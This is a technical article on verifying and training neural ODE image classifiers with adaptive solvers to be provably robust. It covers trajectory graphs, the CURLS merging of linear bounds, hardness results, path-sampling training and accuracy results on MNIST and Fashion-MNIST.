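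A different path does not always produce a different label. The adversarially trained networks kept 95.4% accuracy at ε = 0.1 when PGD attacked the label, although the path attack succeeded on almost every image. Certified training probably makes paths more stable because it penalizes wide bounds on the block's output, which discourages dynamics that vary strongly within the region. The benefit of the larger training radius is less certain, because the two certified rows differ by 8.2 points at ε = 0.1 and the standard deviation over three runs was 7.5 points for the larger radius. Zeqiri and colleagues released the attack code and the trained networks.

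### Attacks on the solver's running time

An attacker can also exploit the step sizes to slow a classifier down. In *AntiNODE*, Haque, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered inputs to make an adaptive solver do more work. In tests on two datasets and three solvers, they report an efficiency loss of up to 335%, which presumably means the amount of computation rose to more than four times its usual level. Inputs made for one solver or network also slowed others, so an attacker may not need access to the classifier.

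Such attacks could overload a service or make it miss a deadline even if every label stays correct. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 attacks that increase the running time or energy use of neural networks. Only one of them, *AntiNODE*, is aimed at neural ODEs, and it makes the solver's steps as small as possible.

The minimum step size of a CAS limits how many steps an attacker can force. With a minimum of 0.02 and an end time of 1, the solver accepts at most about 50 steps however the attacker alters the image, although it may miss its error tolerance as a result. An attack could still raise the number of steps towards that limit for an image that normally needs only a few, and a certificate for the label doesn't rule this out. But a verifier that enumerates every path the solver can take from a region also finds the one with the most steps,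 which gives an upper bound for every allowed image.

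## Bounding every path the solver can take: the trajectory graph

Zeqiri and colleagues store all the possible paths of a controlled adaptive solver in a trajectory graph, which avoids following each path separately. Paths that reach the same time with the same step size share a node and continue together.

### Building the graph

Each node is a pair (t, h): the solver has reached time t and will next attempt a step of length h. The node also stores a box, which gives a lower and an upper bound on each component of the state z(t). An edge runs from one node to another if the verifier cannot rule out that some allowed image takes the solver from the first to the second in one attempted step.

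To process a node, the verifier applies the solver's step to the whole box instead of a single state. A Dormand–Prince step consists only of evaluations of the dynamics network g and weighted sums of the results, so ordinary bound propagation can bound the new state and the normalized error δ. The verifier compares the range of δ with the thresholds of the CAS rule and adds an edge for every decision the range allows. If the solver might accept the step, the new node has time t + h and the new box. If it might reject the step, the new node keeps the time t and the old box but has the smaller step size.

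If another path has already reached the node, the verifier replaces the node's box with the hull of the existing box and the new one, which is the smallest box that contains both.

Zeqiri and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a first step of 1/2, an update factor of α = 2 and an end time of T = 1. The graph starts with the node (0, 1/2). The bounds show that δ is above the doubling threshold, but not whether it exceeds 1. The solver might therefore accept the step and move to (1/2, 1/2), or reject it and retry from (0, 1/4).

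The verifier always continues with the unprocessed node that has the earliest time and, if several share that time, the longest step. Here that node is (0, 1/4). Its δ is certainly below 1 and may be small enough for doubling, so the solver moves to (1/4, 1/4) or (1/4, 1/2). The rest of the graph depends on the remaining error bounds. The table shows one way to complete the graph, with illustrative ranges for δ and a doubling threshold of 1/32.

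| Node | Range of δ | Possible next nodes |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1/2) | 0.1 to 3 | (1/2, 1/2), (0, 1/4) |
| (0, 1/4) | 0.01 to 0.5 | (1/4, 1/2), (1/4, 1/4) |
| (1/4, 1/2) | 0.1 to 2 | (3/4, 1/4), (1/4, 1/4) |
| (1/4, 1/4) | 0.01 to 0.4 | (1/2, 1/2), (1/2, 1/4) |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 0.1 to 2 | (1, 0), (1/2, 1/4) |
| (1/2, 1/4) | 0.01 to 0.3 | (3/4, 1/4) |
| (3/4, 1/4) | 0.01 to 0.3 | (1, 0) |

The node (1, 0) marks the end of the integration. At time 3/4 a step of 1/2 would overshoot the end, so the solver shortens it to 1/4. This is why (1/2, 1/4) has only one successor, even though the solver may keep its step size or double it.

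Some images might reach the node (1/2, 1/2) in one step of length 1/2, and others in two steps of length 1/4. These two calculations give slightly different boxes for z(1/2), and the node stores their hull. The finished graph contains nine paths from start to end. Following them separately would take 43 attempted steps, but the verifier bounds only seven, one for each node before the end.

### Why no path is missing

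A certificate requires the graph to contain the solver's path for every allowed image. For any such image, the solver starts at (0, h₀), because the first step size is a stored constant, and the starting box contains z(0). If the solver reaches a node whose box contains its current state, the true δ lies in the computed range, because the verifier's bounds hold for every state in that box. The graph therefore has an edge for the solver's decision, and the next node's box contains the next state. By induction, the final box contains z(T). The verifier can then propagate this box through the output layer and check the logits.

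The argument depends on the order in which the verifier processes the nodes. An accepted step moves to a later time, and a rejected step stays at the same time with a shorter step. Every edge therefore leads to a node later in the order. By the time the verifier reaches a node, it has added all the edges that lead there, so that node's box will not grow again.

Merging paths is valid only if the solver's next decision depends on t, h and z(t) alone. Some widely used controllers also use the error of the previous step, so a node would have to store bounds on that error too. The CAS limits the number of rejections near the end time, so its next decision there can also depend on how many rejections have already occurred. A verifier has to record that number in the node or allow for both outcomes.

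The argument also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas a computer rounds the result of almost every operation. A verifier can allow for its own rounding errors by rounding all lower bounds down and all upper bounds up, which is called outward rounding. Neither the paper by Zeqiri and colleagues nor the instructions published with their code describe such a measure, so their certificates are best read as statements about the classifier in exact arithmetic. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) computes certificates for recurrent language models in 64-bit arithmetic and rechecks most of the ones it reports with outward rounding, but does not extend them to a deployed 32-bit network.

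An adaptive solver can amplify tiny rounding errors. Suppose the verifier finds that δ is at most 0.9999999 and leaves out the edge for a rejected step. If rounding raises δ to 1.0000001 in the deployed solver, the solver rejects the step and takes a path that is not in the graph. In the earlier CAS example with g(z) = −z, crossing a threshold changed the output by 0.4%, far more than a typical rounding error. Widening the range of δ slightly before comparing it with the thresholds would add the missing edge. A full proof would also have to bound the rounding errors in the states.

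### How loose bounds create extra paths

The range of δ may allow several decisions because different images lead to different decisions, or only because the bounds are loose. The same CAS example shows how loose bounds alone can split a path. The solver uses Euler's and Heun's methods with a tolerance of 0.005, so it doubles the step if δ is at most 1/4. For z between 0.5 and 0.6 and a step size of h = 0.125, the true normalized error is 1.5625·z, which lies between 0.78 and 0.94. The solver therefore accepts the step and keeps its step size for all these inputs.

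Interval propagation gives a different result. The two proposals for the next state differ by

(h/2)·(g(z + h·g(z)) − g(z)).

The interval for g(z) is [−0.6, −0.5], and the interval for g(z + h·g(z)) is [−0.5375, −0.425]. Subtracting the first from the second as if they were independent gives [−0.0375, 0.175], although the true difference lies between 0.0625 and 0.075. δ then ranges from 0 to 2.19, which allows all three decisions. The verifier has to add edges for a doubled step size and for a rejected step, although no input takes either.

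These extra edges can loosen the bounds further. One step of length 0.125 gives the box [0.425, 0.5375] at time 0.125. After the supposed rejection, two steps of length 0.0625 give [0.4270, 0.5398] at the same time. If the solver might then double its step size, both paths lead to the same node, and its box becomes [0.425, 0.5398]. This is about 2% wider than the single-step box, because it also covers a path that no input takes. A wider box widens the range of the next δ, which can add more paths. Any certificate obtained is still valid, but the wider boxes make one harder to obtain.

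Linear bound propagation prevents the split in this example because it keeps the relation between g(z) and z, and so finds the exact range of δ.

Some splits in trained classifiers are real, as the attacks on the solver's path showed, but Zeqiri and colleagues suspect that many paths in their graphs arise only from loose bounds. The bounds can even become useless. According to the code's instructions, certification is expected to fail for time-series models with ordinary training because of overflow, where numbers become too large for the computer to represent.

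### Boxes that grow while the states shrink

Solvers apply the same dynamics network repeatedly, so a little looseness in the bounds at each step can accumulate. Xie and Alanwar worked out when this happens for models that read text token by token and update a fixed-size state. They distinguish looseness within a single update, where the box can be larger than necessary, from looseness across updates, where even the best possible box for one update can lead to an unnecessarily large box after the next.

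For a linear update that multiplies the state by a matrix M, one interval step multiplies the half-widths of the box by |M|, the matrix of absolute values. After t updates the factor is |M|ᵗ, whereas the factor for the smallest valid box is |Mᵗ|. The two are equal if M is diagonal or has no negative entries. Otherwise, positive and negative terms that cancel in Mᵗ may add up in |M|ᵗ.

Their example has two components and the matrix

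M = 0.6 · [1, 1; −1, 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. This matrix rotates the state by 45 degrees and shortens it by 15%. Start from a square box with half-width 1. After two updates the smallest valid box has half-width 0.72, but intervals give 1.44, and they grow by another 20% with every further update.

In the full example, each update also adds a number between −ε/2 and ε/2 to both components. The true state then stays within 4.7·ε of zero. The interval box has a half-width of 2.5·ε·(1.2ᵗ − 1) after t updates, or about 93·ε after 20 updates and 22,700·ε after 50. Xie and Alanwar also built a small nonlinear recurrent network whose states contract while its interval box stays wide however small ε is. In their trained gated recurrent networks, the boxes became uninformative after a few dozen tokens.

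Both kinds of loss affect neural ODE solvers. For linear dynamics g(z) = A·z, an Euler step multiplies the state by I + h·A, where I is the identity matrix. With g(z) = −z and h = 0.5, this factor is 0.5. Because it is positive, all of the widening occurs within each step, where interval arithmetic bounds z and g(z) independently. For a rotation, I + h·A has a negative entry, so boxes would grow too much even if the verifier bounded each step perfectly.

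In an ODE block, unlike in the token-by-token models, shorter steps change the state less, so the growth depends mainly on the end time and not on the number of steps. With g(z) = −z and T = 1, intervals widen the box by a factor of 2 in one Euler step, 2.25 in two, 2.44 in four and 2.57 in eight. The factor never exceeds e, about 2.72. Rejected steps therefore make interval bounds somewhat looser, but in this example they do not cause unlimited growth. For a general end time T the limit is e^T, so the factor can grow without bound as T increases.

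### The size of the graph

The minimum step size h_min limits the number of nodes. Because α is a whole number, every regular step size is a whole multiple of the smallest one, so all times lie on a grid with at most T/h_min points. The step sizes lie between h_min and T, and each is α times the one before, so there are about log(T/h_min)/log α of them. Zeqiri and colleagues multiply the two numbers and obtain at most

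(T/h_min) · log(T/h_min)/log α

nodes. In their image experiments T is 1, h_min is 0.02 and α is 2, which gives 50 · 5.64, or about 282. The number of step sizes has to be whole, and rounding 5.64 up to six gives 300. Shortened steps near the end time can add some nodes outside the grid, but the limit on rejections keeps their number proportional to the number of grid times. With h_min and α fixed, the number of nodes therefore grows no faster than T·log T.

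Zeqiri and colleagues then bound the number of solver steps. A graph with v nodes has at most v(v − 1)/2 edges, and they count one step per edge, which gives a bound of order T²·log² T. For 282 nodes, the bound would be 39,621 steps.

Under the CAS rule, a node has at most three successors, so 282 nodes have at most 846 edges, a much better bound than counting all possible edges. The verifier needs only one bounded step per node, since the same calculation provides the boxes for all its successors. With interval bounds, 282 steps are therefore enough, and the number of steps grows as T·log T. Doubling the end time to 2 raises the node limit to 664 and the limit from counting all possible edges to 220,116.

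The quadratic order applies to a more precise variant, in which the verifier computes linear bounds at each node by substituting back through the graph to the input. Each substitution may pass through all earlier nodes, so the total work grows with the square of the number of nodes.

The paper's abstract summarizes the running time as O(d + T²·log² T), where d is the number of state components. This cannot be the total, because every solver step evaluates the dynamics network on all d components, so the time per step has to be multiplied by the number of steps, not added to it. The total is still polynomial in both d and T, which is the main advance over following every path separately.

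### Linear bounds along several paths

The box at the end node, like the TNODEV boxes, does not record how the components of the final state depend on one another, which can make a proof fail. GAINS therefore builds the graph first, then bounds a quantity such as the difference between two logits by substituting linear bounds backwards along the edges until only the block's input z(0) remains. A rejected step does not change the state, so its edge leaves the bounds unchanged.

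The state is harder to bound after a path splits. In the example graph, the solver at node (1/2, 1/2) goes directly to the end if it accepts the step, and takes two steps of length 1/4 if it rejects it. With g(z) = −z and Euler steps, the final state is 0.5·z if the step is accepted and 0.5625·z if it is rejected, where z is the state at time 1/2. Each expression is correct for the inputs that take its path, but the verifier does not identify which inputs those are, so it needs one upper bound above both expressions and one lower bound below both.

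*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) extended linear bound propagation from simple stacks of layers to general computational graphs, which may branch. A node in such a graph passes its value to all its successors, so the verifier adds up their effects on the output. In a trajectory graph, each input follows only one of a node's outgoing edges, so GAINS can't add the bounds and needs a different rule for combining them.

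The verifier could avoid the problem by keeping the bounds from each path separate, but then the number of sets of bounds would grow with the number of paths. In the example graph, it would have nine sets by the time it got back to the start. If it instead combines the bounds at every node where paths split, it carries only one set back from each node.

### Merging bounds with CURLS

Suppose the verifier has m upper bounds u¹, …, uᵐ on the same quantity, each a linear function of the state z at a node. Zeqiri and colleagues look for a single linear bound a·z + c that lies above all of them throughout the node's box and has the smallest integral, and therefore the smallest average value, over the box. They call this the linear constraint aggregation problem.

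Because all the functions are linear, comparing them at the corners of the box is enough. The task is then a linear program with one set of constraints for each corner. But a box with d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, which is more than 10¹⁵⁴ for the 512 components of the MNIST block.

Their solution, CURLS (Constraint Unification via ReLU Simplification), uses the identity

max(u¹, u²) = u¹ + ReLU(u² − u¹).

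The verifier computes the range of u² − u¹ over the box, which is easy because the difference is linear. If one bound is at least as high as the other over the whole box, the verifier keeps the higher one. Otherwise, it replaces the ReLU with the upper line that linear bound propagation uses for an unstable ReLU, so the sum is again linear. Lower bounds work the same way with the minimum.

Take u¹ = 0.5·z + 1 and u² = −0.5·z + 1, with z between −1 and 1. The difference u² − u¹ equals −z and ranges over [−1, 1]. On this range, the upper line for ReLU(x) is (x + 1)/2, so the merged bound is

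0.5·z + 1 + (1 − z)/2 = 1.5.

The constant 1.5 equals the larger of the two bounds at z = −1 and z = 1, but lies 0.5 above both at z = 0. No single line could be lower on average, because it must reach 1.5 at both ends.

The loss from a split is smaller when the alternative paths have more similar effects on the output. For the bounds 0.5·z and 0.5625·z from the example graph, also with z between −1 and 1, the merged bound is 0.53125·z + 0.03125, which is at most 0.03125 too high.

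When CURLS merges two linear upper bounds, u¹ and u², the result always has the smallest possible integral over the box, in any number of dimensions. The average of a linear function over a box is its value at the centre, which is also the mean of its values at any two opposite corners. The difference u² − u¹ is largest at one corner and smallest at the opposite corner. Every valid merged bound must be at least as high as the larger of u¹ and u² at both of these corners, and the CURLS bound exactly equals that larger value at both, so no valid merged bound can have a lower average.

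CURLS merges three or more bounds one after another, and the result can depend on the order. For the bounds z₁, z₂ and −z₁ − z₂ on the square where both components lie between −1 and 1, merging z₁ with z₂ first and then adding the third bound gives the constant 2. Merging z₁ with −z₁ − z₂ first gives 1.5 − 0.5·z₂, which already lies above z₂ everywhere on the square and has an average height of 1.5, the lowest possible. A node in the trajectory graph has at most three successors, so GAINS never has to merge more than three bounds at a time, but it may have to merge three at many nodes in a row.

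Zeqiri and colleagues compared CURLS with a commercial solver for linear programs. They generated random sets of four upper bounds in d = 5 to 100 dimensions and made the bounds in each set similar, as expected for bounds on the same quantity. Since the solver could not consider all the corners, they started with a random sample of 8·d of them. After each solution, they looked for corners where the resulting bound was too low and added those corners and random variations of them. If the bound was still invalid after 50 rounds, they raised it until it was valid.

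The linear program gave tighter bounds in up to 75 dimensions but took about 100,000 times as long as CURLS. In higher dimensions CURLS was both faster and tighter. The linear program probably fell short of the optimum there because it sampled too few corners and needed a large correction at the end. The test used artificial bounds, so it does not measure how much precision CURLS loses in a real trajectory graph. The speed difference is more clearly relevant, because certifying one image requires solving several hundred merging problems with up to 512 dimensions.

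### Comparing interval, linear and combined bounds

Zeqiri and colleagues measured the benefit of combining interval and linear bounds by certifying Fashion-MNIST classifiers with intervals alone, linear bounds alone and both together, using the trajectory graph each time. The combination had the highest certified accuracy in every setting, followed by linear bounds and then intervals. At a test radius of 0.15, the combination certified 13.3% of images for networks trained with ε_t = 0.11 and 55.0% for networks trained with ε_t = 0.16.

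Intervals can improve on linear bounds because a linear lower bound on a ReLU can be negative, even though the ReLU's output never is. If the input lies between −1 and 1.5, the smallest-area rule uses the input itself as the lower bound, which allows outputs down to −1, while interval propagation gives a lower bound of 0. In a trajectory graph, tighter bounds can also remove edges by narrowing the range for δ.

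These classifiers were trained with interval bounds, which favours intervals in the comparison. Linear bounds might have a larger advantage on networks trained differently, although those networks could have much lower certified accuracy.

Zeqiri and colleagues also compared each method's lower bounds on the logit differences with the smallest differences that a 200-step PGD attack found. On a Fashion-MNIST network at a radius of 0.15, the combined method left a clearly smaller gap between the two than linear bounds or intervals alone. Part of the remaining gap may come from the attack, which can miss the worst image.

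### Why exact verification is still hard

Exact verification is NP-complete, but GAINS can run in polynomial time because, unlike an exact verifier, it can leave an image undecided when its bounds are too loose.

The hardness proof in *Iterated Narrow Networks* shows how such cases arise. It constructs a small ReLU network that, applied repeatedly, imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The network stores the machine's memory as base-4 digits in its own state and reads them one at a time, multiplying a state component by 4 after each digit to bring the next one to the front. Determining whether some starting state leads to a given region then amounts to determining whether some input makes the machine succeed.

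A box quickly loses this information. Each multiplication by 4 makes it four times as wide, so after ten multiplications a box of width 0.000001 is wider than the range from 0 to 1. GAINS would finish quickly on such a network, but its bounds would be too wide to be useful.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* also shows that it is NP-hard to compute the worst-case output of these repeated networks to within any fixed error below 1/4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time verifier must therefore produce bounds that are off by about a quarter of the output range on some of these networks, whether it uses intervals, linear bounds or any improved version of CURLS.

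The paper transfers its results to neural ODEs using Lie–Trotter splitting with steps of length 1 and dynamics that change at integer times. Whether the exact flow of such an equation can simulate a Turing machine remains open. A simpler argument works for Euler's method. If N is the repeated network and the dynamics are g(z) = N(z) − z, an Euler step of length 1 returns z + g(z) = N(z), so a solver with that fixed step performs exactly the same calculation as the repeated network.

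The difficulty increases with the number of steps. If the input gives this number in binary, a few digits can specify an enormous number of steps. The problem is then NEXP-complete, so it provably cannot be solved in polynomial time. GAINS does not contradict this result either, because its running time is polynomial in the end time T itself, not in the number of digits needed to write T.

These are worst cases, and the construction depends on dynamics that magnify small differences. *Iterated Narrow Networks* suggests, but does not prove, that networks may be easier to verify over long times if they never increase the distance between two states. A classifier whose output changes little within the perturbation radius can also be certified even when the bounds are moderately loose, so training the network to be easier to verify is a practical way around the hardness result.

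## Certified training with sampled trajectories, and the accuracy it reached

GAINS can compute bounds for any classifier that runs a controlled adaptive solver, but these bounds rarely prove robustness unless the network was trained with them in mind. Zeqiri and colleagues measured 0.0% certified accuracy after ordinary or adversarial training in every image experiment. They therefore trained their networks on a loss computed from interval bounds, as others had done for discrete networks. This requires bounds on the block's output for every training image in every epoch, and building a full trajectory graph that often takes too much computation.

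### Sampling paths instead of building the graph

MNIST has 60,000 training images, and the main training run goes through them 100 times, so it needs bounds for six million regions. With the solver settings used, a graph can have up to about 282 nodes, and each node requires one bounded Dormand–Prince step. Training must also store the intermediate results of these steps to compute gradients. Early in training, the bounds are loose and most steps allow several decisions, so many graphs would probably come close to the maximum size. Zeqiri and colleagues call the full calculation intractable during training and instead sample up to κ paths from each graph. Sampling saves work only when the graph is large. In the small example graph of the previous section, seven bounded steps cover all nine paths, so sampling a few paths separately would save little or nothing.

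The sampling is organized around the reference path, the solver's path for the unaltered image. The program propagates the box of all altered images through the block, one solver step at a time. If the range of the normalized error δ allows only one decision, the program takes it. If the range allows several, it picks one at random and stores the branching point as a checkpoint. At the end time, it saves the finished path, returns to one of the checkpoints and continues from there. It stops when it has κ paths or runs out of checkpoints.

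The random choice depends on how far the path has moved from the reference path. To measure this, the program codes each decision as 0 for rejecting the step, 1 for accepting it and keeping the step size, or 2 for accepting it and doubling the step size. At every node the path leaves, the program subtracts the code of the reference path's decision at the nearest reference node from the code of the path's own decision. The location index is the sum of these differences. The distance between two nodes, used to find the nearest one, is the difference in time plus the difference in step size. A positive index means that the path has been taking longer steps than the reference path, and a negative index means shorter steps.

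Suppose the reference path covers the interval from 0 to 1 in four steps of 1/4. A sampled path doubles its step size after the first step and moves to the node (1/4, 1/2). The reference path kept its step size after that step, so the index rises by 2 − 1 = 1. If the sampled path then rejects the step of 1/2, it rejoins the reference path at (1/4, 1/4). The nearest reference node to (1/4, 1/2) is also (1/4, 1/4), where the reference path again kept its step size, so the index changes by 0 − 1 = −1 and returns to zero.

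A parameter q controls how strongly the random choice favours such returns. The table shows the probabilities for its initial value of 0.15.

| Situation | Reject | Keep step size | Double step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index zero, reference keeps its step size | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| Index positive, or index zero and reference rejects | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Index negative, or index zero and reference doubles | 15% | 15% | 70% |

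Between epochs 10 and 80, q rises along a sine curve from 0.15 to 0.33, and at 0.33 all three decisions are about equally likely. If five steps in a row allow all three decisions, the probability that a sampled path follows the reference path through all five falls from 17% at epoch 10 to 0.5% at epoch 80.

The next path begins at the checkpoint with the highest score. The score is half the distance between the checkpoint's location index and the average index of the saved paths, minus the number of nodes visited before the checkpoint, minus a further term that also favours early checkpoints. Without the last term, a checkpoint reached after two nodes scores −2 if its index equals the average. One reached after four nodes scores 1.5 − 4 = −2.5 if its index is 3 away from the average, so the program returns to the earlier one. New paths therefore tend to branch off near the start, and an unusual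 location index matters less than an early position.

### The loss and the training schedule

The loss combines a standard term, a robust term and a penalty on the width of the bounds:

L = (1 − w)·L_std + w·L_rob + 0.01·‖u_out − l_out‖₁, with w = (2/3)·ε′/ε_t.

L_std is the cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image, and L_rob is the same loss computed from the bounds along the sampled paths. The current radius ε′ rises from 0 to the training radius ε_t, which raises w from 0 to 2/3. The last term is proportional to the total width of all output bounds, and a total width of 50 adds 0.5 to the loss. This term keeps narrowing the bounds even for images with a robust loss close to zero, where the cross-entropy gradient has almost vanished.

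Training begins with a 50-epoch warm-up in which the block uses two fixed Euler steps of length 1/2 and the radius rises to only 1/255. All images follow the same path in this phase, so no sampling is needed. Training then switches to the controlled adaptive solver for 100 epochs, and the radius starts again from zero.

| Main training, epochs | Paths per image (κ) | q at the end of the phase | Radius ε′ |
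|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 25 | 2 | 0.17 | rising |
| 26 to 50 | 4 | 0.26 | rising |
| 51 to 65 | 8 | 0.31 | reaches ε_t at epoch 60 |
| 66 to 100 | 4 | 0.33 | ε_t |

The coefficients of the Dormand–Prince method suggest why a simpler solver is useful at first. If k₁ to k₄ are the first four rates of change in a step of length h, the method evaluates g for the fifth time at

z + h·(2.95·k₁ − 11.60·k₂ + 9.82·k₃ − 0.29·k₄).

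These coefficients add up to 0.89, but their absolute values add up to 24.7. Suppose the four rates are equal for each image and vary over a range of width w across the region. The true shift then varies by 0.89·h·w, but interval propagation treats the rates as independent and obtains 24.7·h·w, about 28 times as much. An Euler step evaluates g only once, so it has no terms to cancel. The Dormand–Prince bounds stay narrow only if g is almost constant over the whole region, and the warm-up gives the network a chance to make g closer to constant first.

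A loss based on sampled paths may not bound the worst case, because an altered image may take an unsampled path and end outside all the sampled boxes. A robust loss below ln 2 on every sampled path proves the label only for altered images that take one of those paths. As with SABR, the guarantee comes from the verifier that checks the trained network. That verifier builds the complete graph for each test image, so its certificates do not depend on which paths were sampled during training.

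### Ablations on Fashion-MNIST

Zeqiri and colleagues varied parts of this scheme on Fashion-MNIST with ε_t = 0.16. The table shows averages over three training runs, evaluated on the first 1,000 test images, with standard deviations for the certified accuracies.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified, ε = 0.1 | Certified, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scheme | 71.5% | 61.2% ± 2.7 | 54.8% ± 4.1 |
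| Average of the paths' bounds | 71.0% | 60.0% ± 1.4 | 52.8% ± 0.9 |
| Loosest bounds from any path | 69.0% | 57.9% ± 2.1 | 50.9% ± 2.1 |
| q fixed at 0.15 | 70.8% | 60.1% ± 0.7 | 53.6% ± 0.6 |
| q fixed at 0.33 | 68.5% | 57.8% ± 1.8 | 50.9% ± 2.9 |
| q rising to 0.4 | 68.1% | 56.4% ± 4.6 | 49.6% ± 5.2 |
| Reference path only | 71.5% | 60.7% ± 1.2 | 54.1% ± 1.0 |
| One sampled path | 69.0% | 57.8% ± 3.0 | 51.0% ± 3.7 |
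| Four sampled paths throughout | 71.8% | 62.2% ± 1.0 | 54.7% ± 1.5 |
| Reference path and three sampled paths | 69.9% | 59.2% ± 2.6 | 53.4% ± 3.9 |

The second and third rows concern aggregation, which is how the bounds from several paths enter the loss. The full scheme stacks them, treating each path's box as a separate training example. The alternatives average the lower and upper bounds over the paths, or take the loosest bound for each neuron. Only the last option covers all sampled paths with a single box, and it certifies the fewest images of the three. Zeqiri and colleagues attribute this to the minimum and maximum operations, which pass a gradient back only to the path with the most extreme value. Their general description of the loss refers to one box around the final states of all saved paths, but the clean accuracy of their main Fashion-MNIST network matches the stacked version,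 so they probably used stacking for the main results too.

The full trajectory graph also uses the loosest bounds wherever paths meet. If the explanation about gradients is correct, training on the full graph might not certify more images than sampling does, even on a computer fast enough to do it.

The annealing results support staying close to the reference path early in training. Training with q fixed at 0.33 certifies fewer images than training with q fixed at 0.15. Zeqiri and colleagues suspect that a high q wastes training on paths that exist only because the bounds are loose. They describe a schedule that makes decisions near the reference path more likely at first and less likely later, but the schedule they used ends with nearly equal probabilities. The version with q = 0.4, which does make those decisions less likely, had the lowest certified accuracy in the table.

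Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. At ε = 0.1, the full scheme and a fixed q of 0.15 differ by 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.6 points from three runs each. The number of paths seems to matter even less. The full scheme uses 4.1 paths per image on average, almost the same as the version with four paths throughout, so varying κ brings no visible benefit.

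### One path is almost enough

Training on the reference path alone certifies 60.7% of the images at ε = 0.1. The figure is 61.2% with the full scheme and 62.2% with four sampled paths. The 1.5-point gap between four sampled paths and the reference path alone has a standard error of about 0.9, so it could be due to chance. If the gap is real, it comes from following about four times as many paths.

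The reference path requires no sampling. The program runs the solver on the unaltered image, records its step sizes and propagates the box through those steps. This is ordinary interval training on a discrete network with shared weights, except that the number and length of the steps can differ between images. This version is a reasonable starting point for reproducing or extending the method.

Training on sampled paths probably works because all paths use the same dynamics network. If training makes g vary less across the region, the bounds become narrower along every path, including those never sampled. The paths also give more similar results when g is nearly constant, because the step size then hardly affects the final state. Interval training already makes g vary less, since the box can never shrink inside the block, and the width penalty strengthens this effect. In the extreme case,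 the block would shift every state by the same amount, and the encoder would do all the classification. Replacing the block of a trained network with a constant shift would show how close these classifiers come to that case.

Verification still needs the trajectory graph. After certified training on MNIST, attacks changed the solver's path for at least 65% of the images at ε = 0.1, so a proof has to cover other paths even if training can ignore them.

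The choice of path also seems to matter when training uses only one. Training on a randomly sampled path certifies 57.8% at ε = 0.1, about three points less than training on the reference path, although this gap is also within the range of chance. On PhysioNet, a dataset of intensive-care records, a forecast counts as certified if its error provably stays within 10% plus 0.01 of its original value at a radius of 0.05. Training there with one sampled path per series and ε_t = 0.1 still raised the share of certified forecasts from 0% to between 93.0% and 96.2%.

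The ablations cover only one dataset, one training radius, and blocks that run to T = 1. They use the same 1,000 test images as the main results. Zeqiri and colleagues trained on all the training images, leaving none for validation, so if they chose their settings from these comparisons, the reported accuracies may be slightly too high.

### Results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

The main experiments use the small network described at the start for both datasets. Each pixel may change by up to ε, as long as it stays between 0 and 1. The tables list adversarial accuracy first and certified accuracy second, both measured on the first 1,000 test images and averaged over three training runs. Adversarial accuracy is measured using a PGD attack with 200 steps.

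For MNIST the results are as follows.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 23.2% / 0.0% | 2.5% / 0.0% | 0.3% / 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ε_t = 0.11 | 99.2% | 95.4% / 0.0% | 88.3% / 0.0% | 59.4% / 0.0% |
| GAINS, ε_t = 0.11 | 95.5% | 91.5% / 89.0% | 84.0% / 47.2% | 21.4% / 0.2% |
| GAINS, ε_t = 0.22 | 91.8% | 88.5% / 86.8% | 86.8% / 83.7% | 84.5% / 79.7% |

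GAINS certifies 89.0% of the images at ε = 0.1, a radius 51 times as large as the 0.5/255 at which NNVODE and TNODEV verified their MNIST classifiers. The ODE block in the GAINS classifier also has nonlinear dynamics, and the proof covers the solver's calculations.

The adversarially trained network may still be more robust at ε = 0.1, since its adversarial accuracy is 95.4%, compared with 91.5% for the GAINS network trained with ε_t = 0.11. But without certificates, the adversarially trained network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 0% and 95.4%, while the GAINS network's is between 89.0% and 91.5%.

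Certificates also limit how much a weak attack can overstate robust accuracy. Huang and colleagues showed in their gradient-masking study that PGD can greatly overstate the robustness of neural ODEs with adaptive solvers. For the GAINS network with ε_t = 0.22, PGD can overstate robust accuracy by at most 1.7 points at ε = 0.1 and 4.8 points at ε = 0.2, because those are the gaps between the PGD and certified accuracies.

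The network with ε_t = 0.11 loses its robustness abruptly beyond its training radius. At ε = 0.15, the verifier leaves 36.8% of the images undecided, and the certified accuracy varies by 7.9 points between runs. At ε = 0.2, it certifies almost no images. Loose bounds explain only part of this failure, because PGD finds adversarial examples for most images and reduces accuracy to 21.4%. The adversarially trained network, which had the same training radius, keeps 59.4% accuracy under that attack.

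Doubling the training radius to 0.22 raises certified accuracy at ε = 0.2 from 0.2% to 79.7%. It also lowers clean accuracy by 3.7 points and certified accuracy at ε = 0.1 by about two points. The best training radius therefore depends on the expected perturbations.

On Fashion-MNIST, certified training is much more expensive.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.6% | 0.1% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
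| Adversarial, ε_t = 0.11 | 80.9% | 70.2% / 0.0% | 47.1% / 0.0% |
| GAINS, ε_t = 0.11 | 75.1% | 65.7% / 62.5% | 21.1% / 13.3% |
| GAINS, ε_t = 0.16 | 71.5% | 64.0% / 61.2% | 60.1% / 55.0% |

The 61.2% in the last row comes from the ablation experiments, where the same training scheme certified 54.8% at ε = 0.15, compared with 55.0% in the main results.

Zeqiri and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as moderate, which is fair for MNIST with ε_t = 0.11, where clean accuracy falls by 3.3 points. But the loss is larger on MNIST with ε_t = 0.22, where the error rate on unaltered images rises from 1.2% to 8.2%, and on Fashion-MNIST with ε_t = 0.16, where it rises from 11.4% to 28.5%.

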